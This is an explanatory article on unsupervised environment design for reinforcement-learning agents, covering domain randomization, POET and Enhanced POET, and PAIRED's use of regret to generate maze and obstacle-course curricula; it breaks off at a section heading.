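# Unsupervised environment design: training agents and environment generators together

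## What does it mean for a training environment to adapt to the agent?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for training artificial agents in simulation. A human designer supplies a simulator with some details left open, and an automatic process repeatedly fills them in to produce the environments in which the agent practises. Most of these methods choose the details based on the agent's performance, so the environments change as the agent improves. The methods are called "unsupervised" because no person picks the training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the formal statement of the problem.

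The agents learn through reinforcement learning, or trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action given an observation. In nearly all of this work, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The return is the total reward from an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.90 to the return if it arrives after 10 steps and 0.61 if it arrives after 50. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to higher returns become more probable.

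Take a grid maze. Some cells are walls, one is the start and one is the goal. The agent moves one cell at a time, sees only nearby cells, and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal.

### Why one maze is not enough

An agent that trains on a single maze can raise its return by learning to search for the goal or by memorizing a route, such as six steps right and then four down. The memorized route stops working if the goal moves, but both methods collect the reward during training, so the return does not favor searching.

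In an experiment in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), an agent with memory trained on 128 mazes in which it could see only its own position. It memorized its paths through those mazes, and on new mazes it never did better than the random policy it had started from. This setting was deliberately harsh because the agent saw so little, but an agent trained on small randomized mazes in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) also lost performance steadily as the test mazes grew less like its training mazes.

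In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how much variety in training levels it takes to stop agents from memorizing them. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, for 256 million time steps each, and then tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. With a small three-layer network, the gap between training and test scores was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The agent that trained on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all, scored best on the test.

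So a large supply of random levels does much to prevent memorization, at least when the test levels come from the same generator. But it leaves open which levels the agent should spend its time on.

### A simulator with gaps in it

To pose that question precisely, Dennis and colleagues started from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard mathematical description of a task in which the agent sees only part of its environment. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, along with a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), an observation function, a reward function and the discount γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

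An underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, is a POMDP with a set Θ of free parameters that affect the transition function. Fixing the parameters at some value θ gives an ordinary, fully specified POMDP, called a level. For the maze, θ lists the starting cell, the goal cell and the cells with walls. A 10 × 10 grid with exactly 25 walls has more than 10^27 such lists, so an agent will play only a tiny fraction of them.

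The definition also lets θ vary between time steps. Dennis and colleagues used this for a simulated hopping robot, where the free parameters were extra twisting forces on its joints at each step. In the maze, θ stays fixed for the whole episode.

Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that the standard UPOMDP leaves θ out of the agent's observation, so the agent has to explore to find out what sort of level it is in. The free parameters also do not enter the reward function, so adapting the environment changes the situations the agent meets but not the rule for earning reward. The goal cell may sit anywhere, for example, but the agent is rewarded for reaching it on every level.

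Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) relax that last restriction in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*. They pair each level with a separate instruction, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, and adapt the level and the instruction together.

### Once round the loop

The agent in training is called the student. The process that produces new levels is called the generator, though papers also call it the teacher or the adversary. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the generator is a neural network that builds a maze one object at a time. It places the student on its first step, the goal on its second, and a wall on every later step.

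The student then plays the finished maze, usually for several episodes, because a single run is a noisy measure of skill. A reinforcement-learning update adjusts the student's weights. A formula also turns the results into a score for the maze, and a second update makes the generator more likely to build high-scoring mazes. The generator then builds another maze. The curriculum is the changing distribution of mazes this cycle produces.

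Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, write the cycle as a pair of update rules:

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₖ; *D*ₖ)

*p*ₖ₊₁ = *C*(*p*ₖ, *H*ₖ₊₁)

Here *w* denotes the student's weights and *p* the probability distribution over levels, both at round *k*. *D* is the batch of experience the student gathers by playing levels drawn from *p*, and *H* is the record of its performance, such as returns and success rates. The rules are coupled because the student learns from the levels it plays, and what it has learned determines the record used to choose the next levels.

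Domain randomization is what remains if one deletes the second rule. The distribution *p* never changes; the simulator simply draws each maze at random, without regard to how the student is doing. The technique is best known from robotics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomized the textures and other visual features of a simulator so heavily that the real world might look to a network like one more variation. Their object detector, which had seen only simulated images, located real objects to within 1.5 cm. (That was a vision system and not a reinforcement-learning agent, but the idea carried over.)

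Even under domain randomization, the student's experience changes over time. A beginner stays near the starting cell, while a competent student reaches parts of the maze that the beginner never saw. Obando-Ceron and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of levels from the distribution of states and actions within them. All reinforcement learning changes the distribution of states and actions, but an adaptive environment also changes the distribution of levels.

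How much is lost without the feedback depends on what random levels look like. In CoinRun, they already ranged from easy to hard, and an agent with enough training could learn to play nearly all of them well, so randomization worked fine. In mazes, randomly placed walls seldom line up into corridors, as Dennis and colleagues observed, so an agent may hardly ever practise on a real maze. The most extreme case is that of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, who pair tasks with levels. In a random pair, the task may be to open a red door when the level has no doors. They chose a setting in which most random pairs were impossible, and the agent trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems.

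### What changes, and what stays the same

"The environment adapts" can mean several things, because three things can change during training: the student's policy, the distribution of levels, and the generator's own policy, if it has one. The student's policy changes in every method, but the other two don't always change together.

In prioritized level replay (PLR), for instance, the generator is a random sampler throughout training. A separate process, the curator, stores past levels, scores them by the student's results and brings back the high-scoring ones for more practice. The distribution of levels therefore adapts even though the generator does not learn. In PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced together with the formal framework, the generator is itself a network trained by reinforcement learning, so all three parts change during training.

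A learning generator can adapt to a student with little information about it. The PAIRED generator takes as input the half-built maze, the current step and some random numbers, so the student's abilities affect it only through the score it receives after building a maze. If the student improves suddenly, the generator's levels will be poorly matched to it until the generator has learned from new scores. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, instead give their generator a summary of the student's current policy, derived from its behaviour on a set of evaluation environments. In principle, such a generator can make different levels for different students without further learning. They designed the method for settings that allow only limited interaction between generator and student.

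### A fixed formula with a moving target

In most methods, the designer chooses a formula for scoring the generator before training starts, and the formula stays the same throughout. The levels that score well change during training because the formula takes the student's performance as an input. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) gives a general form in which the generator maximizes a utility that depends on both the level and the student's policy. Domain randomization is the special case in which that utility is constant, so all levels score equally and the generator can draw them at random.

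One score in current use is learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* here is the student's success rate on a level. Suppose the student solves a short maze half the time and a long one a tenth of the time. The short maze scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the long one 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the student trains on the short maze. After more training, it solves the short maze nine times in ten and the long one half the time. The scores are now 0.09 and 0.25, so the student trains on the long maze instead, even though the formula and the mazes haven't changed. Much of the literature uses a different score, regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the student's actual return. Under regret, too, a level loses its value once the student masters it.

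A scoring formula therefore does not determine a curriculum by itself. Obando-Ceron and colleagues note that the same rule can produce different training distributions when paired with different learners, and their experiments show this. Working in Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics puzzles, they kept the rule of prioritized level replay fixed and changed how the student learned. They capped the size of the network's weights and changed how the network learned to predict its future return. With the altered student, the unchanged rule produced lower priority scores at all three puzzle sizes, and episodes became shorter. The replayed levels had about as many shapes as before, which counts against the simple explanation that the rule had just started selecting easier puzzles. Average learnability rose on the medium puzzles and fell late in training on the large ones. These results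 come from a single benchmark and a single reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the general conclusion seems safe because the scores are computed from the student, so a different student should yield different scores.

The formula is not always fixed. Dennis and colleagues describe an earlier system by Andres Campero and others in which a teacher proposes goal positions and is rewarded according to whether the student needs more or fewer steps than a threshold to reach them. The designer makes this threshold rise steadily during training, so the teacher's target changes on a schedule as well as in response to the student's progress.

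### Older roots

Very little of this was new in 2020. In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself. The opponent accounts for most of the game's difficulty, and it improves at the same pace as the agent. Asymmetric self-play applied this idea to setting tasks. One agent learns to demonstrate the simplest task that another agent cannot yet do, and the demonstration proves that the task is possible.

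Research on automatic curricula treated the problem as one of scheduling tasks. Jiang describes two examples. Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning favours tasks on which the student's recent returns are rising or falling steeply. ALP-GMM favours regions of the parameter space where the student's return on a new task differs most from its return on the nearest task it has already tried. Both assume that the designer knows the distribution of tasks that will matter in the end. According to Jiang, unsupervised environment design requires the designer to specify only the space of possible levels, not which of them the agent will eventually face. This is an advantage when nobody knows what deployment will look like, but it means that the designer needs some other principle for choosing which levels to prioritise.

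The remaining source of the idea is coevolution, a method from evolutionary computation in which a population of problems and a population of solvers evolve together, and the fitness of each depends on the other. One variant, minimal criterion coevolution, lets any problem or solver that meets a basic threshold reproduce, instead of selecting for the highest fitness. In 2019, an algorithm called POET built on this approach, with obstacle courses as the problems and two-legged walkers as the solvers.

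## How does POET evolve obstacle courses and walkers together?

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) first tested the method by evolving a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that had to solve them. A network that solved at least one of the current mazes could reproduce, leaving randomly altered copies of itself, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. Over a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the networks kept solving them.

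POET stands for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, and "open-ended" refers to this kind of continuing growth. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) reports that Kenneth Stanley, who worked on both algorithms, described open-endedness at a workshop as the tendency of a design process to keep adding complexity and diversity to whatever it works on.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two weaknesses in the rule. First, once a network has solved a maze, it is under no pressure to solve it better. Second, a new maze survives only if some existing network can already solve it. If a mutation makes a solved maze slightly too hard for every current network, the rule deletes it, even if the best network would learn to solve it with a little practice. Mazes can therefore become harder only by drift, when random changes add complexity but some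 current network can still solve the maze. POET instead keeps a new challenge if an agent already makes some progress on it, and then trains the agent there.

### The walker and its courses

Wang and colleagues tested POET on a two-dimensional robot with a hull and two legs. The robot walks from left to right over an obstacle course, using motors at its hips and knees. It senses the ground ahead with ten rangefinders and has 14 other readings, such as its speed and joint angles. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units turns these 24 inputs into four motor commands.

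At each time step, the walker's reward is

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied),

or −100 if it falls, which also ends the episode. The score is the total over an episode of at most 2,000 steps. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, which requires a reasonably efficient gait.

A short list of numbers describes each course: the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. A stored random seed sets each obstacle's position and its size within the range, so the numbers and the seed together define one exact course. A mutation changes some of the numbers by a set amount, such as 0.2 for stump height and 0.4 for gap width, and draws a new seed.

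### One round of POET

POET starts with one flat course paired with a walker that has random weights. Each new course gets its own walker, so POET trains many walkers at once. In each round of the main loop, it trains every walker on its own course. At regular intervals, it also creates new courses and tests walkers on each other's courses.

Training uses evolution strategies (ES), a method that improves a network by trial and error on its weights. In one ES step, the algorithm makes 512 copies of the weights θ, adds different random noise to each, and runs every copy over the course. It then updates the weights:

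θ ← θ + α · (1/*n*σ) · Σᵢ *E*(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here *n* is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy *i*, σ is the scale of the noise, *E* is the score and α is the step size. The sum multiplies each copy's noise by its score, so the weights shift in the directions that scored higher. In practice, Wang and colleagues used the ranks of the scores instead of the raw scores. Other reinforcement-learning algorithms could replace ES.

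POET creates new courses by mutating old ones. A course can be mutated once its walker scores 200 on it, which usually means that the walker can reach the end. The algorithm picks parents at random from the eligible courses and mutates them until it has 512 children. Each child course starts with a copy of its parent's walker. The algorithm discards the child course if that walker scores below 50 on it, because the course is probably too hard to learn from, or above 300, because it is too easy.

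Suppose a walker scores 240 on flat ground, and POET creates two mutated versions of that course, one with low stumps and one with higher stumps. A copy of the walker stumbles on the low stumps but covers part of the course and scores 120, so POET keeps that course. POET discards the other because the copy falls almost at once and scores −90. Minimal criterion coevolution would have discarded both courses, since no walker has solved either yet.

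Many children can pass the filter, but only a few may enter the population. The full listing of the algorithm gives priority to the most novel children, whereas the description of the experiments gives priority to those with the lowest scores. A course's novelty is the average distance between its list of numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all courses that are or have been in the population. Before a child enters, the algorithm also tests every other walker on it, gives it the best one, and applies the filter again, in case the course is already easy for some walker in the population. In the main experiments, the population held at most 20 courses. When it was full, each new course replaced the oldest course and its walker.

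POET generates courses by random mutation followed by selection. No network learns to build them, and the only feedback from the walkers is whether their scores fall inside the band. That test cannot distinguish a hard course from an impossible one, because a walker that stops at the edge of an uncrossable gap may already have the required 50 points. Regret, the score used in PAIRED, would in principle be zero on the part of a course that nobody can cross. In POET, a course that no walker can finish is unlikely to reproduce, since that requires a score of 200, but it can still occupy one of the 20 places until it becomes the oldest.

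### Could ordinary training have solved the same courses?

Wang and colleagues first ran POET with one type of obstacle at a time and chose three courses that it had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. They then trained new walkers directly on each course with the same ES algorithm, five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps. Success required a score of 230, but the best scores were 17.9 on the gaps, 39.6 on the rough ground and 13.6 on the stumps. On two other courses, a staircase with very large steps and a mixture of gaps and stumps, the best scores were 24.0 and 19.2.

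The failed walkers had learned to move forward and then stop in front of a difficult obstacle. On the gap course, one slid a foot down to the bottom of the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. Stopping is a local optimum, meaning that any small change to the behaviour makes it worse. A walker that stops keeps the points it has already earned, while one that makes a clumsy attempt to jump usually loses 100 points.

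A gradual curriculum might escape this trap, so the stronger control trained walkers on a series of courses leading directly from flat ground to the target course. At each stage, every obstacle parameter either stayed the same or moved one mutation step towards its target value, with equal probability. The walker advanced once it scored 200, the score that also allows a course to reproduce in POET. Each control run received as many ES steps as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors.

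For this test, the courses combined stumps, gaps and rough ground. Wang and colleagues graded them by how many of three conditions they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6.0, and roughness of at least 4.5. The standard "hardcore" version of the walker task uses 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Courses that met one condition were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging", and those that met all three were "extremely challenging". The researchers took two solved courses of each grade from each of three POET runs and gave the control five attempts at each course.

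The direct path often solved the courses graded challenging, which suggests that it was a reasonable curriculum. It failed on the two higher grades, and the harder the grade, the further the closest course it could solve was from the target. After creating a course, POET took an average of 638 rounds to solve it if it was challenging and 2,178 if it was extremely challenging.

Both comparisons take their targets from courses that POET had already solved, which favours POET. They show that POET reached courses that the other methods could not, but not that it would reach a course chosen beforehand, and Wang and colleagues say that it offers no such guarantee. The budget for the direct path also seems to leave out the training that transferred walkers had received on other branches, though that computation also helped POET solve many other courses in the same run.

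### Carrying a gait from one course to another

The main difference between POET and the direct path is that POET transfers walkers between courses. At regular intervals, it tests every walker on all the other courses, once unchanged and once after a single ES step of training there. If the best of these candidates outscores a course's current walker, a copy of the candidate replaces that walker.

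In one run, the walker on the original flat course learned to move in a crouch, which was good enough on flat ground. At round 400, POET created a child course with small stumps and started it with a copy of the crouching walker, which kept tripping. After several hundred more rounds, it had learned to stand and jump over the stumps. At round 1,175, POET transferred this upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and went on to develop a faster gait that used less energy.

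To check whether the detour was necessary, Wang and colleagues switched off transfer and trained the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 rounds. Its gait barely changed, and it reached a score of 309, while the upright walker reached 349 with the same amount of training. A curriculum that only moved from easy courses to hard ones would not have produced this improvement on flat ground, because it came from practice on a harder course.

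Such replacements were common. Each of the three main runs made roughly 19,000 replacement attempts, counting one attempt each time a course received the whole group of visitors, and between 49% and 54% of them succeeded. To test whether transfer was useful, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer disabled. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, and the courses they created and solved covered less of the space of possible courses.

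The success rate of one half probably overstates how often a visitor was better than the resident. In the follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) judged that such a high rate suggested many false positives. Training with ES involves chance, and a visitor had to beat the resident only once, either before or after its extra training step. When they required a visitor to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after that step, the success rate fell to about 22%. The stricter version solved courses of the same difficulty and diversity with about 80% of the computation, so most of the discarded transfers had apparently contributed little. The result without any transfer is still evidence that some transfers mattered a great deal.

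### What Enhanced POET changed

The original measure of novelty compared lists of stump heights, gap widths and so on. It worked only because a person had described every course with the same few numbers, and a new domain would have needed a new measure. Enhanced POET compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. A walker that holds one leg in the air may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps. If the walkers rank very differently on a new course than on the existing ones, the new course probably poses a new kind of problem.

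To measure how different two courses are, the algorithm runs all current and archived walkers on each one. It clips very low and very high scores, because they indicate only complete failure or full competence. It then converts the scores to ranks, scaled between −0.5 and 0.5, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two courses' lists of ranks. The calculation doesn't refer to stumps or gaps. On the original obstacle courses, this general measure produced the same range and difficulty of courses as the hand-made one, but took about 82% more computation.

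A general measure of how landscapes differ allowed a much richer description of the terrain. Enhanced POET generates each landscape with a small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations change the network's weights and add or remove nodes and connections. Early networks are simple and tend to produce flat or sloping ground, while later ones can produce jagged terrain with detail at several scales. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two such networks, but Enhanced POET can still compare their landscapes by how the walkers rank on each.

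The remaining addition measures whether a run is still producing anything new. Wang and colleagues track the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A new course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard when measured against every walker produced so far in the run, and only if the system eventually solves it, which excludes impossible courses.

By this count, the original POET kept pace with the enhanced version at first but levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET kept adding courses through all 60,000 rounds, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. The two versions differ in both algorithm and terrain, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau mainly to its terrain, which offered only a few obstacle types of regular shape. They expect even the enhanced version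 to run out of new courses eventually, because this walker's body limits what it can cross.

They also repeated the earlier controls on the new terrain and added PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, in case the failures were specific to ES. From each of five runs, they took the course with the lowest initial score at the early, middle and late stages. The controls either trained directly on the target course or started on flat ground and raised the terrain to its full height in steps of 2%. With as much computation as POET had used on the target, ES and PPO could solve early courses with either method. They did significantly worse than POET on the middle courses and solved none of the late ones, so the earlier result was not just a weakness of ES.

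### Thresholds, cost and specialists

The numbers 50, 200, 230 and 300 apply only to this walker's scoring scale. If the reward for moving forward were 13 per unit instead of 130, a perfect run would score far below 200 and no course would reproduce. Enhanced POET removed the hand-made measure of novelty but kept a score filter, and its ranking procedure also needs clipping bounds. A user in a new domain must therefore still decide which scores indicate useful difficulty. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, successfully reused the original thresholds for walkers whose leg sizes also evolved, but their reward and obstacles were similar to those of the original task.

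POET requires a lot of computation. One run of the original POET took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours, and one run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 cores, or about 216,000 core-hours. This is partly because every course has its own walker to train and the number of transfer tests grows with the square of the population. However, the work divides easily among many processors because each walker trains independently.

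A more basic limit is that POET does not produce a generally capable agent. Each walker trains on one course at a time, with the obstacles in fixed positions, and is exposed to other courses only through inheritance and transfer. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one Enhanced POET run on the first 80 courses that the run had created and solved. Every walker could solve its own course, but none could solve most of the others. Walkers from later courses often failed even on earlier ones. A user facing an unfamiliar course would therefore have to find out which walker, if any, could solve it. ACCEL, a later method, trains a single student in the same walker domain.

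Stensby and colleagues compared POET with a simple curriculum that aimed more directly at general ability. The curriculum rotated through five courses (flat ground, pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs), spending five generations of evolution on each. Whenever a walker scored 150 on one of the four obstacle courses, that course became harder. Both methods had a budget of 384,000 evaluations per run and trained the walkers with a genetic algorithm instead of ES.

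Walkers from the rotating curriculum scored highest on the most difficult unseen courses. POET's walkers did better on flat ground and on courses slightly different from their training courses, but their performance fell faster as the courses got harder. Stensby and colleagues suggest that rapid rotation forced walkers to adopt a careful gait, because a walker that failed on any of the five courses was likely to drop out of the population. However, POET kept a wider variety of body shapes, which was the main aim of the experiment. The experiment's version of POET omitted the extra training step in transfers, and its runs, at about 1,895 processor-hours each, never reached very difficult courses. A full-length run might have narrowed the gap on the hardest tests, although Enhanced POET still produced specialists in much longer runs.

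## Why does PAIRED reward its generator for regret and not for the agent's failure?

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) doesn't need the score thresholds that a designer using POET has to choose for each new task. It rewards its generator when the student does worse on a level than a second agent does. If the generator were rewarded simply for the student's failure, it would learn to build levels that nobody can solve.

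### Walling in the goal

Suppose the generator's reward is the negative of the student's average return. If the student averages 0.8 on a maze, the generator receives −0.8. If the student never reaches the goal, the generator receives 0, the highest reward possible. Researchers call such a generator a minimax adversary because it minimizes the return that the student is trained to maximize.

In a maze, the generator can get its maximum reward by walling off the goal on every side. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, show a maze from a minimax adversary in which the student cannot reach the goal. The student learns nothing from such a maze because every sequence of actions returns 0. Training doesn't push the generator to change either, since its reward is already at the maximum. A difficult but solvable maze would be more useful to the student, but it never gives the generator a higher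 reward than a sealed one, and it gives a lower reward once the student succeeds.

The problem also arises outside mazes. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), an agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and an adversary chooses its training scenarios. If the adversary minimizes the agent's return, it can keep choosing scenarios in which every policy gets the worst possible score.

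A designer can prevent this by restricting the generator, for example by allowing only a few walls. But the right restriction depends on the task and on the student's current skill, so the designer is again setting a threshold by hand.

### Three ways to choose under ignorance

In decision theory, a decision under ignorance is one made knowing which situations are possible but not how likely each one is. Dennis and colleagues treat unsupervised environment design as this kind of decision, with the possible levels as the situations.

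The returns in the table below are invented for illustration. Policy A heads straight for the goal, which is quick in an open maze but fails when walls are in the way. Policy B follows the walls, so it is slower on the easy level but also solves the hard one. In the third level, the goal is sealed off.

| | Easy level | Hard level | Unsolvable level | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average return if the levels occur 90%, 5% and 5% of the time |
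|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.755 |
| Best achievable return | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | | | |

Dennis and colleagues match each way of generating levels to a classical decision rule. Domain randomization corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, which they attribute to Laplace. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another treats them all as equally likely and picks the policy with the highest average return. Suppose that drawing every layout with equal probability produces 90% easy mazes, 5% hard ones and 5% unsolvable ones. Policy A then has the higher average return, 0.90 against 0.755, even though it fails every hard maze.

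That result depends on the designer treating every individual layout as equally likely. If the three types of maze are equally likely instead, policy A averages 0.33 and policy B averages 0.5. Policy A has the higher average only when easy levels are more than three and a half times as common as hard ones.

The minimax adversary corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return. Here both policies have a worst case of 0, because every policy returns 0 on the unsolvable level. A single unsolvable level therefore makes good and bad policies equal under maximin. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe it as a central objection to the rule that its choice depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are.

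PAIRED corresponds to Savage's rule, minimax regret. In symbols, the regret of a policy π on a level θ is

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of *U*(π′, θ) − *U*(π, θ)

Here *U* is the expected return, and π′ can be any policy. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Policy A has a regret of 0 on the easy level and 0.7 on the hard one, while policy B has 0.2 and 0, so the rule picks B. On the unsolvable level, both have a regret of 0 because no policy could have done better. That level therefore doesn't affect the choice, and nobody has to identify it as unsolvable beforehand.

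Dennis and colleagues take their terminology from Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), which studied the axioms behind such criteria. They also give two examples in which the other rules lead to bad choices. In both, returns from 75 to 100 count as success and returns from −1 to 0 as failure.

In one example against maximin, the first policy returns 0 on both of two levels, while the second returns 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the first policy, which always fails, because its worst return is 0 and the second's is −1. Minimax regret picks the second policy, because its largest regret is 1 and the first's is 100.

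An example with five levels shows the problem with maximizing average return. A steady policy returns 75 on every level. Each of five specialists returns 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. If the levels are equally likely, every specialist averages 80, so maximizing the average selects a specialist over the steady policy, which always succeeds. Changing the probabilities does not help, because the five specialists' mean return is 80 on every level, so at least one of them must average 80 or more under any fixed distribution. Minimax regret selects the steady policy because its regret is 25 on every level, while each specialist has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

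In general, therefore, no fixed distribution of levels can reproduce minimax regret, but a distribution that depends on the policy can. Dennis and colleagues prove this for a wide class of decision rules. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best. Their result covers any ranking of deterministic policies, in a simulator with finitely many possibilities, that respects total domination and treats policies with equal, certain outcomes as equal. For any such ranking, there is a way to choose levels for each policy so that ranking the policies by average return gives the same order. For maximin, each policy gets its own worst level. For minimax regret, each policy gets a mixture of its highest-regret level and a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the size of that regret. The proof shows that such a generator exists,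 but training one is a separate problem.

### When does minimizing regret guarantee success?

Preferring policy B in the illustration seems sensible, but a policy could in principle keep its regret low everywhere and still fail on some solvable levels. Dennis and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions that exclude this:

- Every return is either a success, between *S*min and *S*max, or a failure, between *F*min and *F*max, and every success is higher than every failure.
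- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, *S*min − *F*max, is larger than the spread of returns within either class.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any minimax regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible.

Call the gap *C*, and consider a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. This policy and the best possible policy both succeed on solvable levels and both fail on unsolvable ones, so their returns on any level differ by less than *C*. The policy's largest regret is therefore below *C*. Any policy that fails on a solvable level gets at most *F*max where at least *S*min was possible, so its regret there is at least *C*, and it cannot minimize the largest regret.

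The maze reward in the 2020 experiments does not satisfy the condition on the gap. A student that reaches the goal at step *M* of an episode of at most *T* steps receives 1 − 0.9 × (*M*/*T*), and one that never reaches it receives 0. Before discounting, rewards for success range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and failure is only 0.1.

The theorem supports regret as a principle, but it does not guarantee that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable maze under the reward that Dennis and colleagues used. Let *T* be 250, and suppose a thorough student solves every maze but takes 200 steps on one whose shortest route is 10. It receives 0.28 where 0.964 was possible, a regret of 0.684. Suppose another student is fast on short mazes but fails on mazes whose shortest route is at least 100 steps. The best possible return on those mazes is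 at most 0.64, so its regret there is also at most 0.64. If its regret on the short mazes is below 0.684 too, its maximum regret is lower than the thorough student's, and minimax regret ranks it higher even though it fails some mazes. Reducing the time penalty from 0.9 to less than 0.5 would restore the gap that the theorem requires.

### A second agent in place of a perfect one

Calculating regret exactly requires the best achievable return on every level. That requires an optimal policy, which is generally not available, as *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out. PAIRED replaces the optimal policy with a second learning agent, the antagonist. In the maze experiments, the antagonist has the same kind of network as the student and plays the same mazes.

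In each round, the generator builds a level, and the student and the antagonist each play it. Writing π^P for the student's policy (*P* for protagonist) and π^A for the antagonist's, PAIRED then computes

Regret ≈ *U*(π^A, θ) − *U*(π^P, θ).

PAIRED then updates the generator, the antagonist and the student by reinforcement learning. The generator and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's return minus the student's as their reward, and the student receives the negative of that difference. If neither agent can solve the level, the difference is 0 and the generator gets no reward. If the antagonist scores a return of 0.9 and the student 0.2, the generator receives 0.7 and becomes more likely to build similar levels. If the student also learns to score 0.9, the generator's reward for those levels falls to 0.

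The antagonist is on the generator's side, but it can't influence how the student plays, so it can increase its reward only by doing well on the levels. The student, too, can only raise its own return. Each agent can neither control nor observe the other's return, which is just noise in its own reward. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried training both agents on the ordinary reward for reaching the goal and used regret only for the generator. Agents trained this way learned to solve more complex mazes, although the agents tested on unseen mazes were trained with regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED in the simpler form, in which both agents maximize their ordinary return.

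Both agents play each level several times. PAIRED then takes the antagonist's best episode and the student's average:

Regret ≈ max *U*(antagonist's episodes) − mean *U*(student's episodes)

According to Dennis and colleagues, using the antagonist's best episode reduces noise and rewards the generator more accurately for levels that are difficult but solvable. For example, suppose a success is worth 1, the best possible policy always succeeds, and the student and antagonist each succeed half the time. The student's true regret is 0.5, but the agents' average returns are equal, so the plain formula gives the generator no reward on average. If each agent plays four episodes, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16. Using its best episode gives an average estimate of about 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, much closer to the true regret.

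PAIRED must train a second agent to estimate regret. *PACE* (2026) presents prioritized level replay, which trains only one student, as a response to this inefficiency.

### Why the easiest failure pays most

PAIRED produces a sensible order of difficulty because the student's task gives a bonus for speed. Excluding impossible levels would not be enough, since a beginner fails on short and long mazes alike, and a generator rewarded equally for every solvable failure might start with the longest.

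Jaques and Dennis explain this by imagining a perfect antagonist and a student that scores 0 on everything. The regret on a maze is then the antagonist's return. With the maze reward above and *T* = 250, a goal 10 steps away gives the antagonist 0.964 and a goal 100 steps away gives it 0.64. The generator therefore gets the most reward from the shortest maze that the student fails. Once the student solves that maze quickly, the regret on it falls almost to 0, and a slightly longer maze becomes the most rewarding. As the student learns, the generator has to move on to harder mazes.

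If every success earned a return of exactly 1, however slow, both mazes would have a regret of 1 for this beginner, so regret would not favour starting with the short one. Discounting has a similar effect to the explicit bonus because it makes earlier rewards worth more.

With a real antagonist the order is less certain. The antagonist also starts untrained, so the generator gets a reward for a maze only if the antagonist happens to solve it more often or faster than the student. In practice this also favours easy mazes early on, since an untrained agent is more likely to reach a nearby goal by chance.

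### What the equilibrium theorem needs

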